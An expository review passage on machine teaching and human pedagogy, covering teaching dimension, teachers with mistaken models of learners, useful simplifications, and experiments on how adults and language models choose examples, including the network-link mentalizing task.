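Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that the order of these four results holds much more widely. They were interested in robots that work out what people want by watching them. Some people simply do what they want to do, while others act in a way that will show the robot their goal. The proof has three steps:

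- The pedagogical robot's response is the best one to a person who is teaching, so a literal robot can't do better with that person.
- A person who adapts to a literal robot does at least as well with it as a person who doesn't.
- The literal robot's response is the best one to a person who isn't teaching, so a pedagogical robot can't do better there.

Together, these steps show that a literal robot paired with a person who is teaching does at least as well as a pedagogical robot paired with a person who isn't. The proof assumes that the person and the robot want the same outcome, and that the robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects. It doesn't give the size of the difference, which could be zero in some tasks.

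Milli and Dragan also applied both robots to data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of safe and dangerous tiles, some of whom knew that a learner would see their path. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot was slightly better at inferring which tiles were safe, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is probably because people vary in how much they teach, which harms the pedagogical robot more. Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, gives a similar warning about software that learns to outline objects in images from people's corrections. Such software can lose the benefit of reasoning about why a person corrected a particular spot if its model of how people choose is wrong.

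### The right examples for a different learner

So far, the teacher has known how an example affects the learner's beliefs. Machine teaching depends on this knowledge because it looks for the smallest set of examples that will teach a given learner.

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) shows how a teacher can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. In its illustration, the learner has to find a cutoff between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. With random examples, the learner needs about 1,000. A learner who can ask about any point needs about 10, because each answer halves the remaining interval. A teacher who knows the cutoff needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

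The teaching dimension of a hypothesis is the smallest number of examples that rules out every other hypothesis, for a learner who discards any hypothesis that an example contradicts. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, give the example of a cutoff among the whole numbers from 1 to 10. To teach "9 or more", the teacher says that 8 doesn't fit and 9 does, so the teaching dimension is 2. In the die problem, "even" has a teaching dimension of 1 when the only alternative is "2 or 4", because a 6 rules out that alternative. Adding "any number from 1 to 6" raises it to 2, since the teacher now also has to give a number that doesn't fit, such as 3. When the cutoff can be anywhere on a continuous line, no finite set of examples singles it out, and two examples can only narrow it to the gap between them.

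These figures all depend on how the learner works. Suppose two learners have to classify points on a line from −0.5 to 0.5, where points above 0 are positive and points below 0 are negative. One learner discards every cutoff that an example contradicts. The other is a logistic learner, which has a single weight w and judges that a point x is positive with probability:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−wx))

The weight starts at 0, so the learner initially gives every point a 50% chance of being positive. Each example then changes the weight by:

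[step size] × [label − predicted probability] × x

The label is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and the step size is 1. A positive example at 0.01 changes the weight by 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005, and so does a negative example at −0.01. An example at either end of the line changes it by 0.25.

| Examples | Learner that discards cutoffs | Logistic learner after one step |
|---|---|---|
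| −0.01 and 0.01 | Cutoff is between −0.01 and 0.01 | Weight is 0.01 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | Cutoff could be almost anywhere | Weight is 0.5 |

The close pair is nearly useless for the logistic learner, though it is nearly perfect for the other learner. It leaves the logistic learner only 50.1% sure that the point at 0.5 is positive, compared with 56% after the pair at the ends. Fifty repetitions of the close pair would raise this to 56%, while fifty repetitions of the end pair would raise it to about 96%.

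This logistic learner has an easier task in one way, because it has no bias term. Its cutoff is always at 0, so it has to learn only which side is positive and how confident its answers should be. It learns the correct side from either pair. But one mislabeled example at 0.5 would reverse its answers after the close pair, though not after the pair at the ends.

The result also depends on how long the learner trains. Liu and Zhu considered logistic learners that train until they find the best fit to their examples, with a penalty for large weights. Such a learner can get the boundary right from one example, or from two if it has a bias term. Teaching it an exact weight takes more examples, and the number grows with the square of the weight.

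A much smaller error about the learner can still make a teacher miss the target. Zhu and colleagues describe a teacher who wants to convey the line y = x, which has a slope of 1, to a learner who shrinks its estimates towards zero. From one example (x, y), the learner estimates the slope as xy ÷ (x² + λ), where λ is the strength of the shrinkage. The teacher thinks λ is 1. A true example, with x and y both 1, would then give an estimate of only 1/2, so the teacher keeps x at 1 but says y is 2. The learner gets the correct slope of 1 if λ is 1, but only 2/3 if λ is actually 2.

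A learner who knows what the teacher assumed can still get the right slope by treating the example as if y were 3. But this requires the learner to understand the teacher's mistaken model of them, which is a lot to expect of a pupil.

### Misjudging how fast someone learns

Errors about the learning rate can do more damage than errors about the prior. In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, the learner multiplies a contradicted hypothesis's score by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. A learner with a rate of 1 therefore discards the hypothesis, while a learner with a low rate barely lowers its score.

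Suppose a teacher thinks the learner is undecided between a right rule and a wrong one and has a learning rate of 0.9. The teacher then expects two examples that contradict the wrong rule to cut that rule's score to 1% of its starting value and leave the learner 99% sure of the right rule. If the teacher was wrong about the prior, and the learner started out only 33% sure of the right rule, the same two examples still leave the learner 98% sure. If the teacher was instead wrong about the rate, and it is really 0.1, the learner ends up only 55% sure and would need 44 such examples in all to reach 99%.

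*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* shows more generally that, for an error of any size in the estimated rate, there are tasks in which the learner ends up wrong at least half of the time. These are worst cases, and the same error may do less harm in an ordinary task. The paper traces most of the failures to the teacher stopping at the wrong time rather than picking the wrong examples. A teacher who overestimates the rate stops too early, and one who underestimates it goes on too long. The paper suggests that the teacher stop when the learner's answers are good enough, instead of when the teacher's model predicts that they should be.

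### Learners who misapply a rule

People often misjudge what a hypothesis implies, but most of this theory assumes that learners never do, even when they pick the wrong hypothesis. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who wants to convey "numbers ending in 7" and shows 27, partly to rule out "prime numbers". A learner who mistakes 27 for a prime will keep the wrong rule. Telling the learner that 13 doesn't fit would be safer, because few people doubt that 13 is prime.

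Suppose the learner is considering two rules, and the teacher has two examples, either of which could distinguish the rules. The learner misapplies each rule 10% of the time on the first example and 20% on the second. To end up with only the right rule, the learner has to check both rules correctly, which happens 81% of the time with the first example (0.9 × 0.9) and 64% with the second (0.8 × 0.8).

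Whether the teacher should use both examples depends on how the learner uses them. A learner who counts how many examples seem to fit each rule, and picks the rule with the higher count, is right 89% of the time. A learner who discards a rule at the first apparent contradiction is left with only the right rule 71% of the time, down from 81% with the first example alone, because the second example adds another chance to discard the right rule by mistake. Telle and colleagues prove that extra examples can't hurt the learner who counts, as long as the chance of a slip is below one half and is the same for every rule.

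Telle and colleagues tested the approach on GPT-5-nano, a small language model, using rules such as "multiple of 7" and "multiple of 13". First they measured how often the model misjudged whether one number divides another. Then they gave it a number that fit exactly one of five rules and asked it to identify the rule. For numbers the model rarely misjudged, it picked the wrong rule less than 10% of the time. For other numbers, the error rate was often above 50% and sometimes 100%. The link between misjudging divisibility and picking the wrong rule was weaker when the model had to combine two examples. They chose a small model because stronger ones made almost no mistakes with division. Their advice therefore matters most for learners who often make mistakes in the skills the examples depend on, as many schoolchildren do.

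### A learner model that goes out of date

A teacher's correct model of a learner can become wrong when the learner learns something while the teacher is away. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) call this teacher-model drift in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, a conference paper released in August 2026. Their example is a household robot that several family members teach to set the table, none of whom is present for every lesson.

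They measure drift in bits, where each bit is a halving of the possibilities. Suppose the robot is considering eight equally likely places for a mug when its first teacher leaves, and a second teacher narrows them down to two. The first teacher still thinks there are eight, so the drift is log₂(8 ÷ 2), or two bits. On returning, the first teacher picks an example to narrow eight places down to two. If these are the same two, the robot learns nothing, but the lesson brings the teacher's model up to date because the teacher now also thinks two places are left.

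In general, an example delivers at least the number of bits the teacher expects, minus the drift. Drift grows by the full amount of any teaching the teacher missed. It shrinks when the robot tells the teacher something the robot already knows, provided the teacher takes this into account. Mirenzi and Admoni show that this accounting is exact when every example rules out possibilities completely and without error. It is only approximate for the learner in their simulations, which treats wrong possibilities as less likely but doesn't eliminate them.

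In those simulations, four teachers took turns. The number of rounds needed to reach a set standard grew in proportion to the number of features in the task. For a task with 20 features, the results work out roughly as follows:

| How the robot learned | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| Teachers always knew what the robot had learned | 16 |
| Teachers' models drifted, but the robot told them what they had most likely missed | 19 |
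| Teachers' models drifted | 22 |
| The robot chose its own questions | 32 |

Drift made the teachers take more than a third longer, but even teachers with outdated models were much faster than a robot that chose its own questions. The robot's choice of what to tell the teachers also mattered, since statements that only summarized its beliefs gave little or no help in tasks with 20 or more features.

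Mirenzi and Admoni then had 101 people take turns teaching a simulated robot with a teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. Statements that targeted gaps in the teacher's model improved what the robot knew at the end, but the effects were small, at most 0.3 standard deviations. People may not absorb such statements as completely as the simulated teachers did.

### When a false example is best

The teacher who said that y was 2 when it was really 1 was using a false example to produce a true belief. Schoolteachers use false statements in a different way, as when they present Newton's mechanics as simply correct. Ham and colleagues, whose argument for useful simplifications came up in the previous section, explain this as a compromise with a learner who can absorb only so much. Their teacher tries to minimize:

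λ × [expected cost of the learner's errors] + [effort of changing the learner's beliefs]

The effort term measures how far the examples move the learner's beliefs on average. A high λ represents a learner with plenty of capacity, for whom accuracy matters most, while a low λ represents one for whom every change of belief takes a lot of effort.

Their example is about the angles of a triangle, which add up to 180 degrees in flat space and more than 180 on a sphere. In a third, "general" geometry, the total can be equal to, more than or less than 180 degrees. The teacher knows which geometry is correct and can give one of three statements about the total. Ham and colleagues set the penalty for each error by hand. The penalty is 0.5 for wrongly believing that space is flat and 2 for wrongly believing that it isn't. Mistaking the sphere for the general case also has a penalty of 2, and the reverse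 mistake has a penalty of 0.6.

The next table applies these costs to a literal learner who starts by thinking the three geometries are equally likely. For example, after hearing "exactly 180", this learner gives flat space a 75% probability and the general case 25%. If the truth is a sphere, the expected cost is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2, or about 0.88.

| Statement | Cost if space is flat | Cost if it is a sphere | Cost if it is general | Average |
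|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 180 degrees | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| More than 180 degrees | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Less than 180 degrees | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.33 |

When the learner has plenty of capacity, the teacher can use the best statement for each geometry, and all three statements are true. When the learner has almost none, the teacher has to say nearly the same thing whatever the truth is, because varying the statement takes effort. "Exactly 180 degrees" is the best statement on average, so the teacher uses it even for the sphere, where it is false. In the simulations by Ham and colleagues, as capacity increases, the teacher starts to use "more than 180 degrees" for the two curved geometries, and with enough capacity uses only true statements.

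This outcome depends heavily on the penalty chosen for each error. If every error carried the same penalty, all three statements in the table would have the same average penalty, and the teacher would have no reason to prefer "exactly 180". If the penalty were 2 for wrongly believing in flat space and 0.5 for every other error, "exactly 180" would average 1.08 and the other two statements 0.33 each. Ham and colleagues chose their numbers to express the view that oversimplifying does less harm than overgeneralizing. That is plausible for school geometry, but it might not be for a trainee nurse learning about drug doses. A teacher can use the model to judge when a simplification is worthwhile only after someone has decided which errors matter most.

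The simulated teacher produced useful falsehoods only when the model included graded costs and also let the teacher use some statements more often than others. Ham and colleagues have not yet compared the model with real teachers' behavior. The calculation in the table assumes that the learner takes the teacher at face value. If the learner knew that the teacher would say "exactly 180 degrees" regardless of the truth, they would learn nothing from hearing it.

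## Experiments on how adults choose examples

A direct way to test the theory is to give adults a concept to teach and compare the examples they choose with the ones the model predicts. Shafto and colleagues ran three such experiments, each with a different kind of concept, and in each they also asked people to learn from examples. The teachers never met the learners. They chose examples for an imagined learner, and the experimenters told the learners where their examples came from.

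### Rectangles, lines and causes

The 73 players of the rectangle game were students at the University of Louisville. Eighteen of them started as the teacher. They clicked on points on the board, and the computer marked each one as inside or outside the rectangle. The main results come from the rounds with two points.

To compare rectangles of different sizes, Shafto and colleagues divided each one into a three-by-three grid and measured the density of points in the four corner cells and in the other five. The corners had 0.87 of the combined density, compared with the 0.50 expected from random clicking. This means that roughly 84% of the points inside the rectangle fell in corners that cover 44% of its area. The researchers divided the space outside the rectangle into three bands, each of which would have had 0.33 of the combined density if people had clicked at random. The band nearest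 the rectangle had 0.97, the middle band 0.03 and the farthest band none. The model predicts both patterns, but a simple habit of marking corners and edges would also produce them.

All 73 students then guessed rectangles from points. The 18 who had been teachers, and 26 who had not, saw points that the experimenters said a teacher had chosen. The other 29 clicked on two points themselves and found out whether each was inside the rectangle. Learners who understand what teachers do should draw rectangles with the inside points in the corners and the outside points just beyond the edge, but only when they think a teacher chose the points.

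| Where the points fell in the learner's rectangle | Had taught first | Had not taught, but thought a teacher chose the points | Chose the points themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inside points | Corners | Corners | No clear pattern |
| An inside point shown with an outside point | Corners | Away from corners | Away from corners |
| Outside points | Close to the edge | Close to the edge | No clear pattern |

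The 29 students in the last column picked their own points, so their results could differ from everyone else's because they saw different points, because they had a different belief about the source, or both.

The second experiment fixed this problem. It used 27 cards, each with a line between 8 and 22 millimeters long, and most lines were close to the average of 14.5 millimeters. Twenty-eight students at Berkeley each chose three cards to teach someone how the lengths were distributed. The model favors one short, one medium and one long line, because the medium line shows what is typical and the other two show how far the lengths spread. Nearly half the students chose such a set. If the six shortest lines count as short and the six longest as long, three cards drawn at random would include one of each only 18% of the time.

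Another 84 people saw three cards and rated how likely lines of nine other lengths were to belong with them. Some saw cards a teacher had chosen and others saw cards drawn at random. Within each group, the experimenters told some people that a teacher had chosen the cards and told the others that the cards were drawn at random. People who thought a teacher had chosen the cards accepted a narrower range of lengths. This is reasonable, since a teacher would have shown the extremes, whereas a random draw can easily miss them.

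The narrowest judgments came from people who saw random cards and thought that a teacher had picked them. Random sets tend to cover a smaller range than teachers' sets, and these learners treated that range as a teacher's deliberate choice, like the pedagogical learner with random draws in the die problem. The broadest judgments came from people who saw a teacher's cards and thought they were random. The model had predicted the order of all four groups.

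In the third experiment, 86 Louisville students worked on problems about cause and effect. Each problem had three made-up events, and switching one on could set off others, though the links sometimes failed. Thirty of the students taught first, choosing two events to switch on in front of a learner who couldn't see the links. If A causes B and B causes C, a good teacher switches on A, which normally sets off B and C, and then B, which sets off only C. If A and B each cause C, the teacher should switch on A and B once each.

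The best choice is less obvious when A causes both B and C. Under the model, it is to switch on A twice. If everything comes on both times, the result fits a chain just as well, but someone teaching a chain would have switched on the middle event the second time. The demonstration therefore rules out a chain only for a learner who considers what the teacher could have done instead.

The students' choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.96 for two causes of one effect, 0.94 for the chain and 0.97 for one cause of two effects. Each correlation is based on only six possible pairs of events, so a model that correctly predicts the most popular pair will have a high correlation.

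The evidence about learners is weaker. Shafto and colleagues gave learners four cases in which the events alone could not show which causal links existed, but the teacher's choice of events could. Students who had taught first made all four predicted inferences. Students who had only heard that a teacher chose the events made two, missing those in the cases where something unexpected happened. A control group, who thought the person switching things on was still trying to work out the links, also showed a preference in one of the four cases. Across the rectangle and causal games, people who had taught first showed all seven predicted effects, and people who had not taught showed four. Without any preparation, adults seem to choose examples much as the model predicts, but they are less reliable at working out what a teacher's choice implies.

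### Necklaces

A point in a rectangle is part of what the teacher wants to convey. In Ham and colleagues' necklace study, the teacher instead showed a whole, and the learner had to find the parts. In the study, 151 adults played master artisans visiting 18 villages. Each village bought only necklaces that contained its three favorite motifs, patterns of two or three beads in two colors. The teacher saw the motifs and made one ten-bead necklace to convey them to an apprentice. Teachers earned three dollars plus a bonus of up to one dollar, depending on how well learners did with their necklaces.

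There are 1,024 possible necklaces and 220 possible sets of three motifs, so a single necklace always leaves some doubt. Write 0 for one color and 1 for the other, and suppose that the village likes 000, 11 and 001. Two of the necklaces that contain all three are:

| Necklace | Other motifs it contains | Wrong sets of three that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| 0000000111 | 00, 01, 011, 111 | 13 |
| 0001100011 | 00, 01, 10, 011, 100, 110 | 46 |

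The first necklace changes color only once, so it repeats the same few patterns. The second changes color three times, and each change creates patterns that the teacher didn't intend. A learner who guessed blindly among the sets that fit would be right one time in 14 with the first necklace and one time in 47 with the second. A teacher who wants to avoid misreadings will therefore tend to make simple necklaces, even without preferring simplicity for its own sake.

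The teachers did make simple necklaces. Unlike Shafto's group, Ham and colleagues fitted alpha to each teacher separately. The resulting model described the choices far better than random choice among the valid necklaces, but that is a weak baseline. The researchers also scored each necklace by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce its pattern. The model's necklaces were 0.24 points simpler than random ones and the teachers' were 0.57 points simpler, so the model accounted for less than half of the teachers' preference for simplicity.

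Part of the rest seems to come from how people read. To teach 00, 100 and 101, for example, people were more likely to make 0010010100, in which the three motifs follow one another from the left. The model ranked 1000000101 higher, which has a gap in the middle. When Ham and colleagues added a preference for left-to-right order to the model, it fitted the teachers better than any other version they tried. The preference alone, without any reasoning about the learner, fitted less well, as did a plain preference for simplicity.

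In the second half of the study, 295 other people played the apprentice. Each saw 18 necklaces, six made by people, six by the model and six at random, without knowing which were which. They tried to name the three motifs and then to make two new necklaces that the village would buy. The learners named the most motifs after seeing a person's necklace, and the model's advantage over random necklaces was about half as large as people's. People's examples also helped learners most in making new necklaces, but the model's were not measurably better than random ones.

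Even so, the learners found only about one motif in three on average. This was close to the 1.17 motifs a simulated literal learner found, so the low score mostly reflects how little one necklace can convey. In 30% of the rounds, people named motifs the necklace didn't contain, which suggests some weren't paying attention, but excluding those answers didn't change the conclusions.

Simpler necklaces helped learners whatever their source, which explains much of the human teachers' advantage. The teachers' sense of how people read may explain some of the rest, but this is untested because learners never saw necklaces from the left-to-right version of the model. The comparison also put the model at a slight disadvantage, because its necklaces came from the soft rule, with alpha set to match human teachers, and were not always the ones it ranked highest. Necklaces from a stricter version might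 have taught learners better.

### Teachers who can watch the learner

The teachers in these games had to choose their examples without seeing a learner's reaction. *A Computational Model of Inclusive Pedagogy* (2025) argues that education researchers stress the interaction between teacher and learner but rarely build computational models of it. A few experiments have begun to address this gap.

Osborn Popp and Gureckis, in *Ask or Tell*, treated teaching as planning when the state of the world is partly hidden. Fifty people guided a computer student, whose blocks they couldn't see, in building a tower of three colored blocks. At the start of each round, they saw two possible arrangements of the student's blocks. They could then ask a question, such as whether the red block was on the table, or tell the student to move a block. They lost one point for each question or instruction, or two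 if the instruction was impossible. They gained ten points for a correct tower and lost ten for a wrong one.

In half of the rounds, the best strategy the researchers' planning algorithm found began with an instruction, presumably because a useful first move didn't depend on which arrangement was real. People began with a question in 83% of rounds, and scored fewer points than the algorithm as a result. In a second experiment, some people taught a student who ignored one instruction in five. They kept asking questions throughout the round, which makes sense because the blocks could be in the wrong place after any move. Others taught a student who always followed instructions but answered one question in five incorrectly. They sometimes asked questions even when they had seen the starting arrangement and could have worked out everything that followed.

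A preference for knowing where the learner stands also appeared in an experiment in which teachers could neither ask nor explain. Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, asked 243 adults to guide a learner to one valuable object among 64 by rating each of the learner's choices from "very bad" to "very good". The objects differed in six features, such as shape and color. The learner was a program. Its second choice had the right shape and its third had the right shape and color. Its fourth choice always had two features right, but which two depended on the version of the program:

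| Features right on the fourth choice | Average rating (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Shape, which was right twice before, and pattern | −0.27 |
| Color, which was right once before, and pattern | −0.93 |
| Pattern and tone, both new | −1.32 |

A teacher who rated objects by their value or by their similarity to the target would have given all three learners the same score. A teacher who wanted to pass on as much information as possible would have given the highest score to the learner with two new features right, but the participants gave that learner the lowest. Sarin and Cushman think the participants wanted to make sure the learner kept what they had apparently understood before teaching them more. A simpler possibility is that people mark a learner down for dropping something that was right, which requires remembering the learner's earlier choices but not inferring the learner's beliefs.

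Learners can also volunteer information. Those in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching* gave more feedback when the examples didn't suit them, so a teacher can learn something from silence. Suppose a teacher thinks there is a 50% chance that the examples are unsuitable for a learner. If learners speak up 80% of the time when the examples are unsuitable and 10% of the time when they are suitable, silence lowers that chance to 18%. But if the learner is silent because a false rule fits every example, as with the decimals pupil, the teacher becomes more confident in a wrong model of the learner.

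### Automated teachers that infer a misconception

*Toward In-Context Teaching* was an early test of whether software can work out a student's misconception from the student's answers. In one task, the simulated students were learning to add and multiply fractions. Some used the method for addition when multiplying, and would answer 2/5 for 1/5 × 2/5. Others used the method for multiplication when adding, and would answer 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3. Psychologists have found both mistakes among real children. The first kind of student needs to see multiplication problems, especially ones with equal denominators, and the second kind needs addition problems.

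The teacher wasn't told which kind of student it had. In each round it posed a problem, received the student's answer and then revealed the correct one. The paper's model, AToM, finds which kind of student best fits all the answers so far and picks the next example for that kind. Unlike the people in the block game, it never poses a problem just to find out what the student thinks.

With simulated students, AToM did almost as well as a teacher that knew the student's misconception from the start. The language model GPT-4 did better than choosing examples at random, but worse than both AToM and a simple program that guessed the student's misconception at the outset and never revised the guess. Telling GPT-4 the misconception did not fully close the gap with AToM, so part of its difficulty was choosing examples. In a task about number rules with two kinds of student, GPT-4 identified the right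 kind 64% of the time after ten examples but only 53% after forty. By then most students had learned the rule, and GPT-4 seems to have given too much weight to their recent correct answers.

The researchers also tested the number rules on people with some programming experience, who had ten minutes to work out what a mystery machine did. The machine accepted only certain numbers, multiplied each by one constant and added another. An opening hint was right about one part of the rule and wrong about another, which gave everyone a known misconception. People taught by AToM or GPT-4 scored about a third higher than people who saw random examples. The whole benefit came from people with a false belief about which numbers the machine accepted. For those with a false belief about the arithmetic, neither teacher was significantly better than chance.

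AToM identified people's misconceptions 71% of the time and GPT-4 only 53%, yet people learned equally well from both. GPT-4 must have had some other advantage, which seems to be its choice of easier numbers. If the machine computes 3 times the number plus 2, AToM tends to start with a large input such as 47, because few simple rules would turn 47 into 143. GPT-4 tends to start with small inputs such as 0 and 1, which give 2 and 5, and a person can see the rule from these almost at once. AToM's model of the student leaves out the difficulty of arithmetic, so AToM doesn't favor easy numbers. This resembles the necklace result, in which people taught better than a model that was missing a fact about how people read.

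Combining AToM with GPT-4 did not produce a better teacher than either alone. The study used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and language models have improved so much since then that GPT-4's scores are a poor guide to how a current model would teach. The comparison between the two kinds of knowledge is more likely to remain valid.

### When everyone knows the possible answers

In nearly all of these games, the experimenters decided which answers were possible and told the teachers. Learners in the rectangle game knew they were looking for a rectangle, and the apprentices knew they were looking for three short motifs. AToM and GPT-4 both started with a description of the misconceptions a student might have. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) similarly complain that studies of teaching often focus on cases where teacher and learner perceive the same things.

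A teacher can miss a narrower answer that the learner is considering, as in the die problem. For example, a learner in the rectangle game might assume random sampling and think the shape could be a thin diagonal band. That learner would take two points in opposite corners as evidence for the band, and nothing in the game would prompt the teacher to consider it. Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts are much simpler than those taught in schools and that their learners never had to come up with a new concept.

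Fixing the possible answers is useful because it lets experimenters study how adults choose examples separately from how well they know the learner. Adults who know what a learner is considering choose good examples, at least when there are few options. So when a teacher in an ordinary lesson chooses badly, a wrong model of the learner is a plausible cause, though having many more examples to choose from could also be a cause.

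The players had another advantage that a schoolteacher may lack. They were all adults with similar habits, so a teacher could judge an example by imagining their own reaction to it. Someone who reads from left to right can make a good necklace for another left-to-right reader without any theory of how people read. The same method fails when a pupil reads decimals differently from the teacher.

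## Experiments on whether teachers reason about minds or follow rules of thumb

A teacher who makes a clear necklace may have thought about how the learner will interpret it, or may simply like neat patterns. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter needs a problem in which thinking about the learner and following a rule of thumb lead to different choices.

### Revealing one link

Harootonian, Griffiths and colleagues (2025), in *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, built such a problem around a network of circles joined by links. Each circle is worth some points. A learner starts at the top, moves down from circle to circle until it reaches the bottom, and earns the points of every circle on its route. A round has three steps:

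1. The learner, which is a computer program, knows what every circle is worth but knows only some of the links. It takes the best route it can find.
2. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's route, but not which links the learner knows.
3. The teacher reveals one link, choosing the one that should most improve the learner's next attempt.

The teacher never finds out whether the advice helped, and the next round has a new learner.

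In an example from the instructions, the learner earns 4 points and would earn 6 after seeing a link to a circle worth 3. A teacher could find that link by working out what the learner doesn't know. But a teacher could also find it with a simple rule, by adding up the points at the two ends of each link and revealing the link with the highest total.

A made-up network shows how the two methods can disagree. The start leads to A or B, A leads to C or D, and B leads to E or F. A is worth 1 point, B 3, C 1, D 0, E 3 and F 2. The learner goes through A to C and earns 2 points, although going through B would have earned 5 or 6.

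A learner who knew how to reach B and how to leave it would have gone through B, so this learner must be missing either the link from the start to B or both links out of B. If the learner was equally likely to know or not know each link beforehand, five combinations of known and missing links are possible, all equally likely, and the link from the start to B is missing in four of them. Revealing that link helps in the three combinations where the learner already knows a way out of B, and the average gain over all five is 2.2 points. Revealing the link from B to E helps only if the learner can already reach B, so its average gain is 0.8 points.

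Harootonian and colleagues call a teacher who reasons like this the Bayes-optimal teacher. It calculates:

Expected gain from link x = the sum, over every set K of links the learner might know, of P(K | route) × [best score knowing K and x − best score knowing K]

A teacher who follows the reward rule makes the wrong choice here. The link from B to E has 6 points at its ends and the link from the start to B has only 3, so the teacher reveals a link that the learner probably can't reach.

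But a teacher could also make the right choice while ignoring the learner, by finding the best route through the network and revealing its first link, which happens to be the link from the start to B. An experiment can detect this strategy by keeping the network the same and changing the learner's route.

| Teacher | Learner went through A to C | Learner went through B to F |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Reveals start to B | Reveals B to E |
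| Reward rule | Reveals B to E | Reveals B to E |
| First link on the best route | Reveals start to B | Reveals start to B |

Only the Bayes-optimal teacher makes a useful choice in both cases. In the second case, the puzzle-solver reveals a link that the learner has just used.

The researchers compared several such models with each person's whole series of choices. One was a weakened Bayesian teacher that considers which links the learner must know to have taken the route, but ignores what the learner's failure to take better routes suggests. Each model gives every link a score and picks links with probability proportional to e^(β × score), where β works like alpha in the earlier equations. With β at 1, the Bayes-optimal teacher reveals the link from the start to B 56% of the time in the first case, compared with 3% for a teacher using the reward rule. A single such choice therefore favors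 mentalizing over the reward rule by about 16 to 1. It is much weaker evidence for the Bayes-optimal teacher over its weakened version, which also prefers that link.

### How practice and prompting change people's choices

In the first experiment, people taught 20 networks and their mirror images. The researchers scored each choice as its expected gain divided by the largest gain available, so revealing B to E in the first case above would score 36%. People's average scores fell into two clusters. The higher-scoring people chose much like the Bayes-optimal teacher, while the lower-scoring people's choices were closer to what rules of thumb would predict. Scores hardly changed over the 40 rounds, as expected without feedback. The clusters may exaggerate how different these people are, because an earlier conference paper by Harootonian and colleagues describes teachers as blending general rules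 with strategies fitted to the learner.

The second experiment showed that people adapt their strategy to the setting, and the third tried to change that strategy. The researchers registered their plans for both in advance. In the third, people first taught 15 practice rounds. The reward rule always picked the same link as the Bayes-optimal teacher for some people, and a much worse one for others. Everyone then taught the same five test networks, on which the rule was misleading.

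People who had practiced where the rule worked relied on it more and did worse on the test than people who had practiced where it misled them. This is surprising, because nobody found out how their advice had turned out. Perhaps people notice that a rule is bad when it recommends something plainly useless, such as a link the learner has just taken, and a teacher whose rule works would get no such warning.

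Before choosing what to reveal in the practice rounds, some participants had to mark three links that the learner might not know. They taught better than participants who had no extra task, even on the test, when they no longer had to mark anything. Others had to mark three links joined to the most valuable circles. They followed the reward rule more closely and sometimes taught worse, so the first group's benefit didn't come merely from slowing down and studying the network. Both kinds of marking also removed the effect of the practice networks.

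The test came straight after the practice, so the experiment shows that the benefit outlasts the prompt by a few minutes, but not whether it would last a school term. The result does suggest that many people who teach by the reward rule can work out what a learner is missing but don't bother. Harootonian and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort involved. A teacher who follows the reward rule never forms a picture of what the learner knows, so when the teaching goes wrong, a mistaken picture isn't the cause, and more information about the learner wouldn't help unless the teacher used it.

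### The same task with language models

If people avoid mentalizing because it is tiring, a language model, which doesn't tire, might mentalize more. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* presented the networks as text to 12 models. Seven came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini). The others were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Next 80B. All date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have released much stronger models since.

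The Bayes-optimal teacher best described the choices of most models, though those of o3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were more mixed. Most models scored close to the Bayes-optimal teacher, and GPT-4o came closest to people in both average score and spread. Most models also tended to score lower on the networks that people found hard. For seven of them, the correlation with human scores across networks was between 0.76 and 0.89, while for GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick it was not significant.

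The researchers ran each model about 30 to 40 times and treated each run as a separate teacher. For eight of the 12 models, they used a setting that makes the output nearly the same whenever the input is the same, so the runs differed mainly in the order of the networks. Forty high scores from one of these models are more like one good teacher tested 40 times than 40 good teachers, so their narrow spread is weak evidence on whether language models vary less than people.

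Marking links didn't help the models as it had helped people. The models followed the instruction well and tended to mark links that the learner was likely to be missing. But their teaching on the test did not reliably improve, and several models got worse, especially after marking high-reward links. Some had already got worse during practice, when the marks they had just made were still in the prompt.

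One likely reason is that most of the models were already teaching well, so prompting them to infer what the learner lacked could not help much. The paper suggests that a model may also treat the marking as an instruction separate from the choice that follows. The wording may have done some harm too, because in one of the two worked examples of marking, the learner follows a link that isn't in the network.

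The researchers caution that a language model's choice of links could fit the Bayes-optimal model well even if the language model doesn't represent what the learner knows. It could have learned a complicated shortcut that maps routes and rewards to good choices. The researchers suggest testing this with learners who don't plan optimally, since a shortcut fitted to ordinary learners should then fail.

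### What brain imaging adds

The same doubt applies to people, and brain imaging can provide evidence beyond their choices. In *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners’ beliefs*, Vélez, Chen and colleagues (2023) scanned 28 people while they taught, using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. The teachers chose examples to help learners answer abstract multiple-choice questions and predicted how well the learners would do.

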